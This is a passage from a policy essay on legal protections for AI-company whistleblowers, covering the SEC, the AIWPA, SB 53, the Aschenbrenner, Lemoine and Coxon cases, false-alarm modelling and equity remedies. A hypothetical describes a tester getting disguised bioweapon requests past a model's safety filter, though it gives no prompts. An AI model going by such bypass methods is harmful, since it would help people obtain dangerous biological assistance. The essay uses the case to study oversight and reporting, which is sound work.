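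The SEC first enforced the rule in 2015, against the engineering company KBR. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they could face discipline for discussing the matter without the legal department's approval. Holland & Knight's *Overblown?* (2022) notes that the SEC did not identify any employee whom the wording had deterred. KBR still settled and rewrote the statement. Punishing wording that may have silenced nobody seems unfair from a company's point of view, but the SEC would rarely find the people such wording does silence, because they do not come forward.

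Whether companies fear the rule depends on how often the SEC uses it. In the 2024 financial year, the agency brought 11 cases against people and companies that had impeded reporting, the most in any year. The largest penalty so far was $18 million. Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s FY 2025 Enforcement Results* (2026) describes violations of the whistleblower rules as "notably absent" from the following year's results, and the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) on its whistleblower programme does not mention any such cases. The Foot Locker settlement of May 2026 shows that the agency has not abandoned the rule. Critics have also questioned whether the SEC had the authority to adopt it, but the National Law Review reports that a federal court in New York rejected one version of that argument.

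Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to copy the rule for AI. They point out that the current bills protect people who have already spoken but do little for a researcher who is still deciding whether to speak. An AI version of the rule would need an agency willing to enforce it, and the Labor Department, which would handle complaints under the AIWPA, may not be the right one. Its whistleblower office at OSHA told auditors that it does not act directly against restrictive agreements unless an employer uses them to retaliate.

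Those auditors worked for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whose March 2026 report, *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others*, is the main source for the claim that unenforceable agreements still deter people. GAO interviewed officials from four federal agencies and specialists from six organisations that help whistleblowers or advise employers. Most of the specialists said that unclear or very restrictive agreements discourage reports. They said courts probably would not enforce the broadest ones, but employees may not know this. Some added that having to pay a lawyer to check, or fearing a long court case, also puts people off.

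This is the opinion of experienced people, although Sayidali and colleagues cite it as a finding that such agreements chill reporting. GAO did not compare employees who had signed such agreements with employees who had not. The opinion is plausible, but nobody knows how many reports these agreements prevent. It is consistent with Wilson and colleagues' quote from an AI employee who thought that using a government channel would breach a confidentiality agreement.

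GAO also reports that the Federal Trade Commission accepts confidential tips but has no legal power to protect tipsters from retaliation. Commission officials told GAO that the laws OSHA enforces do not specifically protect them either. The commission is now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, so an AI insider might well think of it first. If her employer dismissed her for helping the commission, she would have to rely on state law, such as California's section 1102.5.

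### Classified work

If the government has classified information, an employee who gives it to a reporter, or to an official without the right clearance, may be committing a crime that employment law will not excuse. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student who supports the AIWPA, explains that the bill would not change this because it protects people who provide information lawfully.

Since 1998, employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies have been able to report an "urgent concern" to Congress, such as a serious abuse in a classified intelligence programme. The insider normally goes first to the agency's inspector general, an independent internal watchdog, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the insider can still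 approach the committees, but must follow instructions on how to do so securely.

That route covers intelligence activities, so it would not suit a warning about a model that the same company sells to the public. Another law protects employees of defence contractors who tell Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI won Defense Department contracts in 2025, so some of their staff may already have more protection than they realise. A court might, however, limit that protection to dangers connected with the contract.

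### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on Jan Leike's safety team, in the spring of 2024. He says the company punished him for warning the board about security, while OpenAI says he leaked information.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its model weights or its most important research. He showed it to colleagues and some of the company's leaders, and after a serious security incident he sent it to members of the board. He says the personnel department gave him a formal warning for this. When OpenAI later fired him, he says, it told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

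The alleged leak was a different document, about how to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He says that he removed the sensitive parts first and that sharing such drafts was common at OpenAI. He also says that the passage OpenAI called confidential was about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, and that the company had already discussed that timescale in public. OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

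A court applying the AIWPA would have to treat the two documents separately. The memo to the board closely matches the kind of report the bill protects, because it described what the bill calls an AI security vulnerability and he sent it to people with the authority to fix the problem. But the bill does not list outside researchers among the people who may receive a protected report, so it would not have covered the document he shared with them, however harmless it was.

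The case would then depend on why OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner. If he could prove that the company gave the memo as a reason, he would easily show that it contributed to the decision. OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed him for the other document alone. The best evidence would be how it had treated other people who shared drafts. The Information reported that OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, at the same time, also for alleged leaking. OpenAI's defense would be stronger if Izmailov had shared similar material and had never complained about security, and weaker if many others had shared similar material and kept their jobs.

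Outsiders cannot say who would win without the court records that such a case would produce. He probably could not have brought one under the law in force in 2024, because a company that protects its own secrets poorly usually breaks no law. SB 53 would help him a little today. Large frontier developers must now describe in their published frameworks how they secure their unreleased model weights, and he could report a developer that failed to do what it described.

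The AIWPA would have given Aschenbrenner a fair hearing, but it would not have protected him over a document that had little to do with his warning. The same could happen to any insider who reports carefully to the board but mishandles something else.

### Reporting a failed biological safeguard

Suppose a tester checks a filter meant to stop a model from helping people make biological weapons. She disguises 200 dangerous requests as innocent ones, and the filter lets 60 through. The company's published safety framework promises that the filter blocks at least 95% of such requests. Her managers see the result and release the model anyway.

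Her report to the government should include:

- the name and version of the model, and whether the public can use it;
- which safeguard failed, and when she tested it;
- the result, 60 failures in 200 attempts, and what the company's biologists thought of the answers that got through;
- the promise in the framework;
- whom she told, when, and what they decided;
- where the company keeps the test records.

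An official can understand this without knowing any biology. The failure rate was 30%, and if her requests were a fair sample, the true rate is very likely between about 24% and 36%. The company promised no more than 5%. If that promise is materially misleading, the company may have violated SB 53, so the trade-secret immunity should also cover her. If the company had promised nothing, she would be reporting only a danger and could not be sure of the immunity, which would give her a second reason to leave out anything her employer might call a trade secret.

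She can omit the wording of the disguised requests, the model's answers, the names of the organisms and techniques, and all of the company's code. None of it would help an official decide whether to open an investigation.

Somebody will eventually have to read the answers to judge whether the filter let through anything dangerous or only facts from a school textbook. That person should be a government biologist with access to secure computers. The Energy Department's national laboratories employ such biologists, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models for dangerous abilities. SB 53 names California's attorney general as a recipient of reports. The office's lawyers could handle the first report, but it would need to borrow the experts.

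The tester does not have to give investigators the hazardous material herself. If she says where the records are, investigators can demand them from the company or watch someone repeat the test on the company's computers. She then has no reason to copy dangerous files to a personal device, which would create a security risk and give her employer a good reason to dismiss her. However, the company might delete the records first. Investigators should therefore order it to preserve them as soon as they can, since destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime.

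LawAI recommends a designated government office or hotline for AI reports, run by people experienced in handling sensitive information about AI security. It adds that companies would worry less about their secrets if this were the only channel the law protected. But under that rule, if the staff ignored the tester's report, she would have no other protected way to raise her concern.

### Whether the government can keep the secret

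Government agencies can fail to protect secrets too. In January 2024, intruders got into a system where the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal agency that helps others defend against hackers, kept chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weaknesses. The agency found no evidence of theft, but it warned the plants that the intruders might have seen the files. A collection of reports about AI companies' weaknesses would be just as attractive a target.

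The information in a whistleblower's report is at risk before anybody reports it, because it is on the company's computers and companies get hacked too. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and stolen details of its technology. A report to an agency creates another copy, which adds some risk, but an agency that acts on the report might get the company to protect the original better.

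The risk added by the extra copy depends mostly on what it contains. A thief who stole the tester's report would learn that one filter fails about 30% of the time. That might encourage him to attack the model, but he would still have to work out how, unless he also had her prompts and the model's answers. So agencies should tell people not to send prompts and answers like these, and should inspect them at the company where possible.

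Secrets reported to the government could also become public through records requests. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. It also requires state officials to consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety before sending a report to the legislature or the federal government.

The insider's name is also at risk. GAO found that agencies try to protect it but may have to reveal it in court, and that employers can sometimes find evidence of a report by monitoring staff messages. Whistleblowers who want to claim a reward from the SEC can report anonymously through a lawyer. A similar arrangement for AI would keep the name out of any stolen file, though colleagues might still guess it.

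### Going to the press

Private-sector employees who talk to reporters usually have little protection. Boeing dismissed two auditors who had told a Seattle newspaper about what they saw as weaknesses in the company's financial controls. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled that Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports to the authorities and to supervisors but not to the media.

This rule protects secrets, but it relies on the authorities to act on reports. If an agency ignores a report, perhaps because it is too busy or has no power to act, the public may not learn of the danger. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) gives the example of Christopher Wylie, who risked a lawsuit over his non-disclosure agreements when he revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles. Several federal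 inquiries followed, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty.

Robert MacLean, an air marshal, had a harder choice than Wylie because his disclosure could have helped an attacker. In July 2003 the government warned of a possible hijacking plot and then, to save money on hotels, cancelled marshals on some long flights. MacLean complained to his supervisor and to an inspector general's office. When neither helped, he told a television reporter. Members of Congress protested, and the agency reversed the decision within about a day. It dismissed him nearly three years later. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the whistleblower law for federal employees could protect him, because a regulation, not a statute, had forbidden the disclosure.

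MacLean's warning worked faster than any official channel was likely to, but it also revealed to potential hijackers that some flights would have no marshals. If the agency had not reversed its decision, he might have made an attack easier. An AI insider who told the press that a biological filter was failing would take the same risk. She could reduce it by not explaining how to get past the filter, but some readers would start looking for a way.

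Computer security researchers face this problem regularly. When they find a flaw in a product, they commonly tell the maker privately and allow about 90 days to fix it before they publish. The EU's whistleblower directive sets a similar deadline. Unless the danger is imminent, an authority has three months to act, or six in justified cases, before the directive protects an insider who goes public.

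American legislators could adopt the same deadlines for AI but limit what the insider may reveal. The law could protect her if she told the public that a named model had failed a test, that the company knew, and that an agency had done nothing. It would never protect her for publishing model weights, weapons instructions or working attack methods. A company would still lose some commercial secrets, but it could avoid that by fixing the problem before the deadline.

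Such a rule would be harder to apply to a model whose weights anyone can download, because waiting three months would not make the announcement safer. The insider would have to weigh the help that even a warning without details gives an attacker against the time it gives hospitals and health agencies to prepare. She should not have to make that judgement alone, which is another reason for an agency to have experts who can answer her within days.

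## False alarms and the capacity to sort them

An agency whose experts answer insiders within days will hear from some who are mistaken, and time spent examining a danger that doesn't exist delays work on real ones. Dedicated protections encourage both true and false reports, so the value of these protections depends partly on how well whoever receives the reports can tell which are true.

### Errors, disagreements and lies

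Suppose a tester reports that her company has released a model whose biological filter fails 30% of the time. She may be honestly mistaken, perhaps because she read the results for an older version and engineers repaired the filter before the release. Anyone who compares the version numbers can settle this in an afternoon.

She and her managers may instead agree on every fact but disagree about the risk. She thinks there is a one in 50 chance that somebody will use the model's answers to hurt people within a year, while they think it is one in 10,000. No document can show which estimate is right. A year without such harm would be only weak evidence against her estimate, since she had given it a 98% chance. If the agency persuades the company to repair the filter, nobody will learn whose estimate was better.

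Or she may be lying, and have altered the test log to support her story. Investigators who find the original log can expose her.

People who make honest errors are often the same people who give true warnings, so a law that punished every mistake would silence true warnings as well as mistaken ones. Liars have no such claim to protection, but an agency can't tell from a report alone whether it is true, mistaken or dishonest, and a company accused of something serious may well call an honest error a lie.

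### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

The best-known disputed warning from inside an AI company came from Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google. In 2021 he began testing LaMDA, the company's system for building chatbots, for discriminatory or hateful language. He noticed it talking about its rights and came to believe it was sentient, or able to feel. In April 2022 he sent executives a document containing some of the conversations. Tiku (2022) reports in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* that two senior people reviewed his claim and rejected it.

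Lemoine also spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical conduct at Google, and introduced LaMDA to a lawyer. Google described this as trying to hire a lawyer, but Lemoine says in *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022) that he only made the introduction. Google put him on paid leave on 6 June for breaching confidentiality, and the Washington Post published Tiku's article five days later. In July, Google dismissed him for breaking its employment and data security policies (CNN, 2022).

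He was almost certainly sincere. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, used to introduce him to new colleagues as "Google's conscience". He still held his view when he told Ruggiero (2023) that the AI had woken up.

But nearly all the experts who commented thought Lemoine was wrong (Kahn, 2022, *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*). Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the technology, argued that LaMDA had learned to predict patterns in human dialogue, so a convincing imitation of feelings was no evidence that it had any. Mitchell read a shortened version of Lemoine's document and saw a computer program rather than a person.

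Google's reviewers weren't hostile to the idea of AI sentience, and one of them, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, had just published an article arguing that systems of this kind were moving towards consciousness. But Lemoine's evidence was weak. When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered no, and Lemoine explained that it was telling her what she wanted to hear. If he counted a yes as evidence of sentience but dismissed a no as politeness, nothing LaMDA said could count against his claim. An official could have spotted this flaw in an hour without any theory of consciousness.

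Lemoine lost his job of about seven years over the affair. Google said it had reviewed his claim extensively and spent "many months" trying to clarify the matter with him, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google fires software engineer who claimed LaMDA AI chatbot is sentient*. Google also mentioned 11 reviews of LaMDA, but those examined the system in general, so they are little evidence of how much effort Google spent on his report.

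Lemoine's claim may also have discouraged later warnings. *The Lemoine Effect*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, argues that the most easily alarmed person usually raises an alarm about AI too early. Experts correctly dismiss it, and people then find it hard to raise the same concern after the technology has improved. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it. The supplement also quotes 2025 instructions in which Anthropic and OpenAI told their models to treat AI consciousness as an open question. It presents these instructions as companies suppressing awkward answers, but they also suggest that Lemoine had not made the subject impossible to discuss. An agency could guard against the effect by recording why it rejected a report and checking whether the reason still holds for newer models.

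Dedicated protections would probably not have saved Lemoine's job. Neither SB 53 nor the AIWPA would cover his claim that a chatbot had feelings, because that would not be a danger to public safety. The AIWPA might cover what he told the committee if he reasonably believed that Google had broken a federal law, but it would not cover what he gave the newspaper.

### What happens when protection brings more of everything

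An invented example shows how false alarms could overwhelm an agency. Suppose people at AI companies have 500 serious worries a year, of which 10 concern grave dangers and the other 490 are mistaken. Suppose also that protection raises the share of grave worries that insiders report from 20% to 60%, and the share of mistaken ones from 2% to 8%.

| | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
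| True reports of grave dangers | 2 | 6 |
| False alarms | 9.8 | 39.2 |
| All reports | 11.8 | 45.2 |
| Share of reports that are true | 17% | 13% |
| Grave dangers found if the agency examines every report | 2 | 6 |
| Grave dangers found if it can examine only 20, chosen at random | 2 | 2.7 |

Protection triples the number of true reports, but it also adds about seven false reports for each extra true one. An agency that can examine only 20 reports finds 2.7 grave dangers on average, instead of the six it would find by examining them all. Most of the benefit disappears, though the agency still finds slightly more than it did without protection.

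To find the break-even point, let K be the number of reports the agency can examine. With protection it finds K × 6/45.2 grave dangers on average. Without protection it finds two, as long as it can examine all 11.8 reports. Protection therefore helps if:

K × 6/45.2 > 2, or K > 15.1

An agency that can examine 16 reports gains from protection, and one that can examine 15 loses very slightly. If an agency can't keep up even without protection, the number of grave dangers it finds depends only on the share of reports that are true, so protection helps only if true reports grow by a larger factor than false ones. Here true reports triple while false ones quadruple, so such an agency would find fewer grave dangers than before.

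Finding more dangers also has to be worth the cost. Protection brings 33.4 extra reports, four of them true, so an agency that examines them all does 8.35 examinations for each extra grave danger it finds. If an examination costs $100,000, counting the company's time as well as the agency's, each of those dangers costs $835,000 to find. Suppose the danger is a 1% chance of a $1 billion attack, which is an expected loss of $10 million. The extra work pays for itself if reporting the danger has more than about an 8% chance of preventing the attack, and the chance might be lower than that if the agency has no power to act.

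Nobody knows how many worries AI insiders have, what share are grave, how protection changes the two reporting rates, or how often a report would prevent harm. The nearest evidence is Heese and Pérez-Cavazos's rough estimate that complete job protection would raise workplace safety complaints by 36.9%. An increase of that size would take the agency in the example from 11.8 reports to about 16, and it could still examine them all in full.

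The assumption that the agency chooses reports at random is also pessimistic, because officials can read them first. Suppose a quick reading lets the agency discard half of the false alarms but leads it to wrongly discard one true report in ten. That leaves 5.4 true reports and 19.6 false ones. If the agency then examines 20 of these 25, it finds 4.3 grave dangers on average, compared with 2.7 without the quick reading, and it doesn't have to hire anyone to do full examinations.

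### What the experiments found

*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) describes an experiment on how protection affects reporting. At the University of Hamburg, 648 people, nearly all of them students, played a game for real money in groups of four over 30 rounds. In each round, an employer could break a rule to earn money at a bystander's expense. An employee knew whether the employer had broken the rule and could ask a prosecutor to investigate. The prosecutor knew only whether the employee had asked. At the end of the round, the employer could dismiss the employee, and about half of the employees were so unproductive that the employer earned more by dismissing them. In the version with protection, the employer could not dismiss an employee who had reported her.

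| | No protection | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Unproductive employees reported real misconduct | 76% | 97% |
| Productive employees reported real misconduct | 64% | 89% |
| Unproductive employees reported innocent employers | 23% | 81% |
| Productive employees reported innocent employers | 14% | 38% |
| Share of reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
| Prosecutors investigated after a report | 93% | 65% |
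| Share of misconduct that stayed undetected | 29% | 38% |

Protection persuaded more employees to report real misconduct, but it also brought many more false reports. Prosecutors investigated a smaller share of reports, and more misconduct escaped detection. Employers did not break the rule significantly less often.

The payoffs explain much of this. A prosecutor lost 20 points for investigating an innocent employer and nothing for leaving one alone. If the employer was guilty, he lost 10 points for investigating and 20 for doing nothing. If a report is true with probability p, he loses an average of 10p + 20(1 − p) points by investigating and 20p by ignoring it, so investigating is better only when p is above two-thirds. The share of true reports was 71% without protection, just above that threshold, and 58% with it, so a prosecutor who cared only about his points was right to become more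 sceptical.

An official who hears about a possible bioweapon faces very different stakes. If a fruitless examination loses c and a fruitful one gains b, examining a report is worthwhile when p, the probability that the examination is fruitful, is above c/(b + c). In the game, c was 20 and b was 10, so the threshold was about 67%. If the benefit of preventing a disaster is 100 times the loss from a fruitless examination, the threshold falls to about 1%, far below even the 13% in the invented example.

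In another version of the game, employees won protection only if an investigation found misconduct. False reports fell sharply, and 76% of reports were true, more than in the game without protection. But prosecutors investigated only 79% of the time, no more than in a similar version where 54% of reports were true. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may underestimate how reliable reports are when they know the reporter is protected. If officials do the same, a dedicated law could lead them to take true warnings less seriously.

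They don't recommend the stricter version as policy, because courts can take years to establish whether a report was right. They mention a German nurse who had truthfully reported misconduct by her employer. Several German courts refused to reverse her dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favor.

Protection worked somewhat better when the employer had nothing to gain by replacing an unproductive employee. Reporting of real misconduct nearly doubled, and employers paired with these employees broke the rule in 32% of rounds instead of 50%. Prosecutors were just as sceptical as before, but the extra reports seem to have deterred some misconduct.

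The experiment probably exaggerates the problem of false reports. Employees always knew the truth, so every false report was deliberate. They lost nothing by lying, and the prosecutor had no way to question them. An AI insider has to name a model, a test and a date, and risks their reputation by lying. The fall in investigations is more worrying, since real officials are busy too.

Unverifiable reports raise another difficulty, which *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró I Miquel, 2019) analyses mathematically. If an authority acts only when somebody reports, the wrongdoer can infer from its action that somebody has reported, and can retaliate. People who foresee this stay silent. As Mechtenberg and colleagues explain the result, the authority should therefore avoid matching its investigations too closely to the reports it receives.

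Inspecting some companies that nobody has reported makes it harder for a company to tell whether an insider reported it. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of being reported this year, and the agency inspects 90% of reported companies and no others. An inspection then proves that somebody reported the company. If the agency also inspects 30% of unreported companies, an inspected company can infer only a 25% chance that somebody reported it. This protects insiders in small teams, provided that inspectors request a wide range of records and not just the test that the insider described. But the extra inspections take time from the same experts who examine reports.

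Severe penalties can also make reports less informative. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, model a person who might abuse several others. When the punishment is large compared with what he gains from the abuse, each victim's decision to report depends heavily on whether she expects others to report, so the reports reveal little about what happened. The model fits AI testers poorly because they usually see the same evidence as their colleagues, though they too may wait for someone else to report first.

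### What the legal filters remove

Legislators can try to reduce false alarms by protecting fewer reports. Narrower protection makes reporting riskier, so it mainly deters careful people who aren't sure they qualify. Agencies can still read reports that aren't protected.

| Filter | False reports it removes | True warnings it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable belief | Claims that no informed colleague could share | Correct hunches, especially from people who saw little of the evidence |
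| Substantial and specific danger | General unease about a company's speed or direction | Slow or unfamiliar dangers that nobody can yet describe precisely |
| SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk | Few, because it sorts reports by the size of the harm | Well-supported warnings about smaller harms or attacks directed by people |
| Penalties for knowing falsehood | Lies | Honest warnings from people who fear that the company will call them liars |
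| Internal reporting first | Misunderstandings that a colleague can clear up | Warnings that managers delay, or whose evidence disappears |

A stricter reporting threshold can help an overloaded agency but harm a well-staffed one. Suppose that in the invented example it halves the false alarms, to 19.6, but also cuts the true reports from six to four. An agency that can examine only 20 reports then finds 3.4 grave dangers on average instead of 2.7, while one that can examine them all finds four instead of six. Legislators who expect to fund a well-staffed agency should therefore choose a looser threshold than legislators who don't.

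A reasonable-belief test excludes the fewest true warnings because it judges an insider by what she could have known. For the same reason, it lets through many honest errors. Mechtenberg and colleagues note that claims about complex inside information can look reasonable and still be wrong. The test also doesn't require most experts to agree with her, which matters in a field where they disagree so much. Lemoine might have failed it anyway, since he told Tiku that he had reached his conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist.

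The phrase "substantial and specific" makes a report easier to check, because the insider has to say what could happen and how. But it disadvantages anyone worried about an ability that no earlier model had. Hastings-Woodhouse, writing about a government-run project, suggests broadening the phrase to cover a reasonable belief that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. A law for private companies with that wording would filter out very few reports, because almost any criticism of a developer might make a catastrophe slightly less likely.

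SB 53's threshold could even make the average report less accurate. An insider who has seen a model injure one person has strong evidence of a small harm, while one who predicts 51 injuries from a single attack has to guess at the attacker's skill, the target and the response. The law protects the second insider, but it protects the first only if the company has also broken a rule. The threshold is a reasonable way to reserve a small office's time for the largest risks, but a poor way to identify false alarms.

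Another possible filter would protect only people who report a breach of the company's own policies. Officials could check such reports easily, but Bullock and Arnold object that the rule would discourage companies from adopting strong policies.

Penalties for lying are the easiest filter to defend, and much of the law already exists. Deliberately lying to a US federal agency about something important is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The EU's whistleblower directive requires member states to punish people who knowingly report false information. Honest people have much less to fear from these penalties if the accuser has to prove that they knew a report was false. If a mistaken tester instead has to prove that she believed her own report, a company with good lawyers can frighten her.

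A rule that insiders must go to their employer first would catch many honest errors before any official spent time on them. The tester who read results for the wrong version would learn of her mistake at that stage. The rule does less for disagreements about risk, since managers who have already judged a danger acceptable will usually say so again. Lemoine, for example, went to Google's executives first, and after they rejected his claim he took it outside the company.

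The rule needs exceptions for urgent dangers and for managers who might destroy evidence. New York's general law has both. It also excuses an employee who reasonably believes her supervisor already knows about the problem and won't correct it.

### Who would read the reports

Uuk and colleagues assumed a competent regulator in their expert survey, but the bodies that would receive reports vary widely in how well they could sort them.

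California's attorney general has several thousand employees, including many lawyers and investigators, and can demand documents and sue developers that break SB 53. For technical questions, the office could hire outside evaluators, perhaps using the state's new certification system, as long as they don't also work for the company under suspicion. SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish anonymised totals of insiders' reports every year from 2027. These totals would be more useful if they also showed how many reports led to an investigation and how many proved correct.

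The EU's AI Office has the best combination of skill and power. In 2025 the European Commission said the office employed more than 125 people, including technical specialists, though many of them work on research funding and general policy. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to serious risks. Since August 2026 the office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and impose fines. It can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Its reporting tool lets officials ask an anonymous insider follow-up questions, which should help them clear up honest errors.

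Congress can attract attention quickly but is poorly equipped to check a technical claim. A member of the House can employ at most 18 permanent staff, who deal with every subject from pensions to foreign policy. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. A House office advises members on working with whistleblowers but does not investigate the claims. Committees can force companies to produce documents, but the majority party normally controls that power. A member may also want to publicise a dramatic warning before anyone has checked it, so a false alarm could do more damage in Congress than in an agency that works privately.

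The federal agencies with the technical skill to evaluate AI models are mostly not the ones with the power to investigate companies. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models but can't compel a company to hand one over. The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents, but it mainly looks for deception and unfair practices, and it has fewer than 1,500 employees. Its consumer reporting system received more than six million reports in 2024, mostly about fraud and identity theft. The agency could easily overlook a tester's warning about a biological filter if she submitted it through the public form.

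The SEC shows that a large number of reports need not overwhelm an agency. Its whistleblower programme received nearly 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, but two people sent more than 14,000 of them. Staff can deal with thousands of tips from one person far faster than with the same number from separate people. The SEC also has a dedicated office and long experience of sorting tips, although its expertise is in securities, not AI.

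Bullock and Arnold think handling reports well may matter even more than protecting the people who make them. They warned California in 2025 that, unless it set up a process, it would probably have no clear chain of command for assessing a report, sharing it securely and acting on it. One agency could receive a warning while another employs the biologist who understands it and a third has the power to demand the records.

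The staffing need not be expensive. If one specialist needed three weeks to examine each report in the invented example, three specialists could examine all 45 in a year, and about 30 could examine ten times as many. Recruiting them would be harder, because AI companies want the same people and can pay them much more than governments can.

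## Pay, equity and rewards for reporting

AI experts' high pay makes them hard for governments to recruit, and it also gives them more to lose if they report their employers. An insider who reports a danger risks her salary, her shares and perhaps her career, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. She may still report out of conscience, or stay silent out of loyalty. In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) found that people who cared more about fairness than loyalty were more willing to report wrongdoing. Legislators can change how much an insider loses by reporting, though they have little influence over her conscience or loyalty.

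### What a report could cost

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares that vest over several years. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. The table shows what an insider could lose and whether the AIWPA would restore it.

| At stake | What could happen after a report | Whether the AIWPA would restore it if she won |
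|---|---|---|
| Salary | It stops when the company dismisses her | Yes, doubled |
| Unvested shares | She forfeits them when she leaves | Unclear |
| Vested shares | The company tries to cancel them | Probably |
| Access to company-run share sales | The company leaves her out | Probably |
| Legal fees | She pays them, or finds a lawyer willing to wait | Yes, if they are reasonable |
| Right to live in the United States | She may lose a visa tied to her job | No |
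| Future jobs | Other companies quietly avoid her | Only if she can prove the loss |

The US Senate bill doesn't mention equity, but it bans discrimination in the terms of "employment or post-employment". That should stop a company from excluding a former employee from a share sale because she made a protected report. The bill also allows "any other appropriate remedy", so a judge could perhaps order the company to give her the shares she would have earned.

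Unvested shares are the most doubtful item. Gitau and colleagues point to *Shah v. Skillz*, in which a California appeals court held that stock options are not wages. The decision doesn't bind a federal court interpreting the AIWPA, but an employer's lawyers would cite it. Sayidali and colleagues warn that a court might also consider the value of a private company's shares too speculative. They want Congress to add a sentence that makes taking back equity unlawful retaliation. This would protect shares the insider already owns, but courts would still have to decide how to treat shares that never vested. Gitau and colleagues would therefore add equity to the bill's definition of back pay.

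### A worked example

Suppose a tester earns a salary of $300,000 plus shares worth $300,000 a year at the current price. The company fires her for reporting a danger, and she takes a job that pays $200,000 and offers no shares. Two years later, she wins her case under the AIWPA. The share price has quadrupled by then.

These figures are invented, but the rise in the share price is plausible. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025. In November 2026 it ended its first day of trading at $1.3 trillion, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

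The tester has lost $200,000 in salary, plus shares that would now be worth $2.4 million. Her award depends on what the court counts as back pay.

| How the court treats the unvested shares | Double back pay | Compared with her loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | $0.4 million | $2.2 million short |
| Counts them at the price on the day of her dismissal | $1.6 million | $1 million short |
| Counts them at the price on the day she wins | $5.2 million | $2.6 million ahead |

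Reinstatement would restore her salary, but she would receive the shares that would have vested while she was away only if the court also ordered it. Even the amendment that Gitau and colleagues propose doesn't specify which day's share price to use, although the choice makes a difference of $3.6 million in this example.

Gitau and colleagues suggest that remedies which leave out equity cover only 20% to 30% of the harm. This shortfall comes mostly from the rising share price. If equity makes up 44% to 57% of pay and salary makes up the rest, an award of twice the lost salary would replace 86% to 112% of total pay at an unchanged share price. It would replace much less for someone who soon found another job, because courts normally subtract what she earned in it.

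She might also lose her case. If she has a 40% chance of winning, she would receive an average of $2.08 million under the most generous reading, which is still less than her loss. Doubling an award makes up for the risk of losing only if she has at least an even chance of winning, and few retaliation complaints have had odds that good.

Before she reports anything, she doesn't know whether the company will retaliate. If she puts the chance at 25%, the expected cost of reporting is:

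0.25 × ($2.6 million − 0.4 × award)

Her expected cost is $610,000 if the court ignores her shares and $130,000 if it counts them at the later price. So Congress could remove most of that cost without paying rewards, by requiring courts to count shares at the later price.

### Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon gave up equity without facing any retaliation. He announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after four months at the company and two months before any of his shares would have vested. In his post, he accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*.

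Supporters and critics both called Coxon a whistleblower, but he rejects the label. In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he says he revealed no company secrets and only said in public what AI researchers say in private. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, though he feared competition would force it to cut corners. Neither SB 53 nor the AIWPA would have helped him recover his shares, because he lost them under a vesting rule that applies to anyone who leaves early.

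Giving up the shares made it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing, but he still owned shares in OpenAI, where he had worked before. When a Stanford professor asked him in November whether this damaged his credibility, he called the OpenAI shares "blood money" and admitted that he liked money (NDTV, *I Like Money, Bro*). A few days later he promised to donate their full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard.

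His OpenAI shares would probably lose value if governments acted on his warning, so he was largely speaking against his own interest. He might have profited from attacking only Anthropic, but he accused both companies. Some critics suspect that his resignation was part of a coordinated plan to win regulation favourable to the largest companies. He told Hindustan Times that he had decided to leave on his own and only then sought advice from friends and AI safety advocates.

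His motives matter because he was offering a judgement about the future, not a fact that an official could check.

### When silence pays

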